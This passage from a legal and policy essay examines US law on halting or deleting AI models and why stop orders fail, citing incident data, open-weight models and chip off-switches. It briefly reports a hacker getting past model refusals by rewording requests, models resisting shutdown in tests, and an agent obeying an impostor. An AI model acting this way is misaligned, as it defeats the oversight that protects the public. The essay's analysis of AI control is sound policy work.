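Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from review for arbitrariness under the Administrative Procedure Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821). To challenge the June letter, Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

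### When the government can act before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. This usually means that the owner gets notice and a chance to respond before the government acts. In a case about an AI system, the parties would dispute whether the government could act first and hold the hearing afterward. In the EU, by comparison, an AI provider normally has at least ten working days to respond.

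Courts answer that with a test from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned a man whose disability benefits stopped before he had an oral hearing. They weigh:

1. how much the decision affects the private party;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help; and
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

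George Eldridge lost because the decision to end his disability benefits depended mostly on medical reports, he could see the evidence and reply in writing, and he would get full back pay if he turned out to be right. But Justice Lewis Powell's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, restates the rule that some form of hearing must come before a final loss of property.

An older case seems to allow more. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage warehouse because they believed the meat had gone bad. The warehouse company refused, arguing that the poultry was sound and would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing, and that destroying the meat would also destroy the evidence.

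The US Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908) upheld the city's power to destroy bad food before holding a hearing. Guarding the barrels of food until a hearing would have cost money and might not have worked. The owner could also sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. But the Court called the inspectors' closure of the entire warehouse until the company handed over the barrels "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". An agency that shut down all of a developer's models to force the withdrawal of one would be open to the same criticism.

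The *Mathews* factors come out differently for a temporary halt and for deletion:

| | Disabling a model for two weeks | Deleting the only copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the company loses | Two weeks of sales, and perhaps some customers | The cost of training, and sales until it has a replacement |
| If officials are wrong | The company can restart the model | The company has to train it again |
| Value of a hearing beforehand | Modest, if one follows quickly | High, because the model is the best evidence of what it can do |
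| Government's need for speed | Strong, if harm is under way | Weak, once the model is offline |

In a real emergency, a court would probably let the government disable the model first, provided that a hearing followed soon. Unlike Eldridge, the company would not be reimbursed for what it lost in the meantime, in its case sales. The June letter to Anthropic would be vulnerable because it gave no reasons, which left the company nothing specific to rebut at a hearing, whether before or after the model was disabled.

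The poultry case is a weak precedent for deleting a model, even though it allowed destruction. Storing a large model's weights offline costs very little compared with their value, so the reasons for not guarding the poultry until a hearing hardly apply. Suing afterward is also a less dependable remedy than it was in 1908. Federal employees are now generally immune from ordinary damages claims over their work, and the government has kept immunity for many discretionary decisions. A court would therefore have good reason to require a hearing before deletion, unless officials could show that keeping even an offline copy was too risky.

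Mark and Scher call due-process concerns about licensing "negligible". They reason that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than diseased food, so courts would probably let a regulator act first in an emergency. But a judge would also consider the strength of the evidence, and Mark and Scher accept elsewhere that the government would need evidence of an impending emergency. Such evidence can be harder to assess than the condition of poultry, which an inspector can smell, because experts can disagree for weeks about whether a jailbreak matters.

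Mark and Scher are also less sure how courts would treat a developer that already held a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. An AI company might claim a similar right. They suggest issuing licences that expire unless renewed, so that no company acquires an indefinite right to operate.

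Customers have a weaker claim to a hearing than the developer does. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's funding, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A hospital that relied on an AI model would probably have no right to a hearing before the government disabled the model.

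Mashaw objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the *Mathews* test concentrates on technique and neglects questions of value. This criticism is fair in disputes like Anthropic's, because a hearing can catch technical mistakes but also makes officials justify themselves to a company that suspects they are punishing it.

### Whether code, weights and outputs are speech

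A developer could argue that software and AI-generated text are speech under the First Amendment. If so, an order requiring official permission before anyone can use or publish a model would be a prior restraint (a restriction imposed before the speech takes place), which courts rarely accept. The government would first reply that much of an AI system is not speech.

The leading cases come from the 1990s, when the United States controlled encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the program's source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so *Bernstein* binds no other court.

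In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges should also consider what the code does. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The injunction targeted the program's function, regardless of any ideas its code might express.

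Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI as follows:

- The algorithms for training and running a model are probably protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them.
- The weights are probably not protected. Nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and they instruct a machine, like the object code that the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling.
- The outputs are probably protected as the speech of the person using the model, but not as the model's own speech.

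If the First Amendment protects a model's outputs, a developer would have a good argument that an order to destroy the model's weights could restrict speech, even if the weights themselves express nothing. Restricting the equipment people use to speak can restrict their speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though blank paper expresses nothing.

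Two rulings from 2025 leave unsettled whether AI output is protected speech. In May, Judge Anne Conway, hearing the Florida lawsuit over Character.AI, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In August 2025, a federal judge in Sacramento struck down on free-speech grounds a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Both rulings are compatible with the view that AI output is protected when a person uses the model to say something.

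If the outputs are protected, the result depends largely on why the government acted. An order that targets the content of a model's answers must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is a hard test to pass. If the order targets what the system does, the government needs only an important interest and a reasonably close fit. An order to stop an agent from breaking into a server should therefore be easy to defend. It would be harder to defend an order to stop a chatbot from explaining how to break in. Mark and Scher admit that content and conduct are hard to separate, partly because most safety tests examine text.

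They are fairly confident that a licensing system could survive even if models count as speech. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The June letter imposed a licence requirement without any published criteria, which would have been a serious weakness if a court had treated access to Fable 5 as speech.

Mark and Scher are much less confident about banning the publication of AI research. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a judge found that *The Progressive* magazine's plan to explain how a hydrogen bomb works met that standard, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.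 Mark and Scher know of no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative danger.

The strength of a free-speech challenge depends on an order's purpose as well as its severity. The challenge may be strongest against a mild order that lets officials decide who can receive which answers. It is weak against an order to delete a model because its training data was collected unlawfully, even though deletion ends all the model's output. A rule against recording children without consent, for example, has nothing to do with what the model says. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law for a similar reason. If the government deleted a model because of its answers, however, a court would ask why filters or a temporary halt would not have been enough.

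### Compensation for a halted or deleted model

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A company can seek compensation even if it accepts that the government's order was lawful. Mark and Scher warn that the cost of developing a model might support such a claim, but they do not analyse this possibility.

A claim for compensation over an access restriction is weak. In the 1990s, Mitchell Arms sought compensation after the government revoked its permits to import certain rifles. A federal appeals court refused because the company had no property right to sell the rifles in a market the government controlled. A developer that loses its foreign customers to export controls would probably be refused compensation too.

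A takings claim over a temporary halt is only slightly more promising. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and Fable 5 was unavailable for only nineteen days. To decide whether a temporary restriction is a taking, courts look at the owner's losses, what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested, and the kind of government action involved.

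Deletion is different because it destroys the whole asset. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and in a 2015 case about raisins that the government must pay when it physically takes movable goods. But there are two main exceptions that let the government destroy property without paying for it.

The first is nuisance. Nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers others, so an owner loses nothing it was entitled to when the state stops such a use. The Court treated the spoiled poultry in Chicago as a nuisance and held that any value it had for other purposes did not matter. This reasoning fits a model that is attacking hospitals much better than one that might help someone attack them. Unlike spoiled poultry, which has little value for any purpose, a general-purpose model may also get nearly all its value from its other uses.

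The second exception is for emergencies. In December 1941, the US Army blew up oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the owners were not entitled to payment for the depots. The government could make a similar argument if it destroyed a model's weights because hackers were about to steal them. That argument would be less convincing if officials had weeks to move the weights somewhere safe.

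The ban on bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire much faster, is a closer parallel to deleting an AI system. A federal rule of December 2018 classed the devices as machine guns, which are illegal, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' claim for compensation in 2021, reasoning that their ownership had always been subject to the ban on machine guns. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that bump stocks were not machine guns, but by then many owners had destroyed theirs.

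A company that built its model from unlawfully obtained data would have the weakest claim to compensation for deletion, since it had no right to benefit from the data. The strongest claim would belong to a company that broke no law and lost a valuable model because officials feared what it might do. No court has decided such a case.

### National security and secret evidence

Judges often defer to the government's assessment of a threat to national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations on the US list of terrorist groups. The Supreme Court upheld a law against this, although the law restricted speech and the government had no proof of an imminent attack. The Court accepted officials' judgment that even peaceful help frees resources for violence.

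Mark and Scher rely heavily on *Holder* because it suggests that the government need not wait for a disaster before restricting a model. They think its reasoning fits a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons, but that some courts may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract. *Holder* concerned listed terrorist groups and a law that Congress wrote to address such groups, so it would give less support to an order against an American company under a statute about something else.

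Courts also require some evidence before they defer to the government. In March 2021, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in AI and 5G and on an award to its founder. The two courts in Anthropic's supply-chain cases disagreed about how far to trust the government's explanation.

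In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence behind the order and respond to it. Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence, and the ruling did not cancel the order.

If Anthropic had sued in June, it could have cited *Ralls* to demand the unclassified evidence against Fable 5. That might have included the Amazon researchers' report, but not any intelligence about who planned to use the jailbreak.

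The government usually keeps evidence secret to protect an informant or a method of surveillance, but evidence of a jailbreak often reveals neither. If the developer has not yet deleted the model, officials can give it the prompts and let it repeat the test, without revealing why they were worried about a particular attacker. The developer could then contest claims about what the model does, though not about how likely anyone is to misuse it.

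## Why a lawful order may fail to stop the system

An order that would survive any court challenge may still fail to stop an AI system. The recipient may be unable to carry it out, or may control only one of many copies. Halting the system can also cause damage.

### What stopped the systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database began with 1,400 incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded them without seeing each other's answers. Perez then settled their disagreements, partly by personal judgment and partly with rules fixed in advance. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

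Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these 1,213 cases, or about 80%. In the other 241, a company or other private body withdrew the system 76 times, a government agency ordered it stopped 58 times, a court did so 41 times, and a platform or cloud company cut it off 34 times. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it only 32 times.

Perez did not count orders that were issued but not carried out, so the 80% is not a failure rate for government orders. Many of the harms were over before anyone could have given an order. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. Weeks later, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the harm was already complete,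 so the study does not count this as a stop.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, nobody had provided a way to stop it. The gap was legal or institutional in 506 of those cases and technical in 126. One of the legal or institutional gaps involved COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it, even after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew. In the Tesla crash, the gap was technical because the car needed a better way to detect the trailer.

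The balance between the two changes with the kind of harm and the kind of system:

| | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, whatever the harm | 5 | 30 |

Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, so the category includes driverless cars. Of the 30 technical gaps in this category, 15 involve vehicles, eight involve robots and only six involve software agents, so they provide little evidence about the agents that recent bills are meant to control. The 51 technical gaps involving physical harm also include systems that don't move, with 18 concerning chatbots, mostly over self-harm or medical advice.

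Agentic systems did stop more often, in 32% of incidents against 18% for systems that only produce output for someone else to act on. Perez does not determine why. Permits may be part of the reason, as in Cruise's case.

### How far to trust the figures

The two coders agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Some of that agreement is due to chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores are 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, although this scale tends to give low scores when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

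Much of the disagreement was about companies that could have switched off their own systems but had no duty to. One coder might classify such a case as an unused means of stopping the system, and the other as a missing legal power. Agreement between the two models did not guarantee a correct answer either. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where they had agreed and changed the answer in five.

The rule on deepfakes and similar content also inflates the legal majority. Perez used a version of it to settle 78 disagreements, and counting those cases as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to 68%. This check is incomplete because the coders had already applied the rule in many other cases.

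The database covers only publicly reported harm. It probably omits cases where an operator quietly stopped a system before it hurt anyone, so the true share of dangerous systems that nobody stops may be well below 80%. The contrast between physical and other harms is more convincing than any of the totals because it is so large.

### Copies outside the reach of an order

Some orders fail even though the recipient obeys, most obviously when other people have already downloaded the model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to control who uses the model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight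 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that a safety nonprofit gave it.

An order may also fail to reach derivatives of a model. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A similar law could require hosting sites to look for identical copies of a forbidden model, but the sites would miss fine-tuned versions unless they had some other way to recognise them.

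Courts can also issue orders against people they cannot name. In *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011), the English High Court barred unidentified people from distributing private images taken from a woman's missing phone. A similar order could cover whoever is sharing a model's weights, but enforcing it against them would still require finding them.

A government may be unable to enforce an order against a foreign provider, even one that is easy to find. In 2017, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. Google had a business in Canada that the court could penalise, but a developer with no staff or property in a country can deny that the country's law applies to it, as DeepSeek did in Italy.

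The best downloadable models come from outside the United States. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If the US government stopped American companies from publishing weights, anyone could still download a more capable model from China.

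### Does restricting one model bring any security?

Maldonado opposes restricting an American hosted model if open-weight or foreign models already have the same dangerous ability, because the restriction would not improve security. Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

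Uren's main example is a careless hacker in Ethiopia who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies, and he got around those by rewording his requests. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer.

The argument is convincing for routine hacking like this. Cost would not deter such a hacker from switching either. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

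This reason is much weaker for the newest abilities, because open-weight models lag months behind the best closed ones. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

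Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

A restriction can therefore gain time, which AISI describes as a window for defenders to prepare. In June, the order against Anthropic could have gained some. GLM-5.2, released that month, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model from February, so it was no substitute for Mythos 5. But the window closes quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, reports that by September an open model was within two points of Fable 5 on a general index of ability.

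The time gained helps only if defenders use it, and the June order took the strongest models away from them too. Defenders also have to get fixes to users faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Keeping a closed model offline would not have protected those users.

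### When stopping causes harm

On 5 July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stopped for the night on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure slowly leaked. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll, and it derailed in the centre of the town. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

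The firefighters dealt correctly with the danger they could see, but the engine they shut down was also helping to hold the train. Canada's transport ministry responded with rules on securing parked trains. AI systems can have similar hidden functions. Suppose a hospital uses one model both to answer patients' questions and to sort urgent test results. An authority that halts the model because it gives patients bad advice also stops the sorting, so a doctor may not notice a dangerous result until the next morning.

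An agent may also be halfway through a task when it is stopped. If it is moving patient records to a new database and has deleted the old entries but not yet written the new ones, a sudden halt could lose the records. Cutting the power might destroy the logs staff would need to work out which records had moved. American workplace-safety law addresses this problem in factories by allowing even an operation that poses an imminent danger to be shut down in "a safe and orderly manner". The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt in a safe state, but Perez notes that it does not define one.

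Making a system easy to stop also creates a risk that an impostor will give the order, so an emergency command needs some proof of who sent it. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Remedies before and during a halt

Maldonado would have any required evaluation of open-weight models take place before publication. Testers would have to examine the model without its safeguards, because users can often remove them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied when the testers asked again. Such checks are the best remedy when the developer is domestic, but they would not stop a foreign developer from publishing. They can also miss an ability that someone later brings out with more training.

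Halting a running system should not depend on its cooperation, since some models have acted against their own shutdown in tests. Perez proposes emergency orders for cloud companies and model-hosting services, to be used only to prevent serious, imminent harm. An order would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, limit the disruption to other customers and set conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short period unless the agency justified a renewal. The companies involved would also need a joint plan before the system went into use.

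Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers worked together voluntarily against Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", which supports making such cooperation compulsory. A legal duty would solve that problem within one country. But a cloud company may not know which model a customer is running, and the duty would not reach copies on people's own machines.

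### Off-switches in processors

An off-switch in the chip could stop some of those copies. Perez discusses a 2024 proposal by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers to build a security module into each processor. The module would check for a licence key that expires after a set period. If the manufacturer or a regulator did not issue a new key, the chip would stop, even in a foreign data centre whose owner ignored the order.

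How long each key lasts would matter a great deal. A chip that received a monthly key yesterday could run a dangerous agent for almost another month. If keys lasted only a minute, as in the design Nitzberg described, an ordinary network fault could shut down harmless systems. Withholding a key would also stop everything else running on the chip, and would still require good evidence.

Chips already sold would keep working without the off-switch module. If the module were fitted only to data-centre chips, smaller models could also still run on consumer graphics cards without it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for these cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. An off-switch would therefore be most useful against large new models.

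### Backup systems

Of these remedies, only backups help both when a stop fails and when it succeeds too abruptly. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting emergency patients or supplying water. This would cost money in ordinary times, and staff would have to practise, but officials could then halt a model without first finding out everything that depends on it.

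Physical equipment would also need a manual control that anyone could use without a password, and people would have to know it is there. In February 2026, a man was trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes.

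Perez also suggests delaying irreversible actions, for instance by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The delay would have to be short or limited to risky actions, since some payments and messages are urgent. In the kitchenware shop, a one-hour hold on large orders would have given the owner time to cancel the 400 frying pans.
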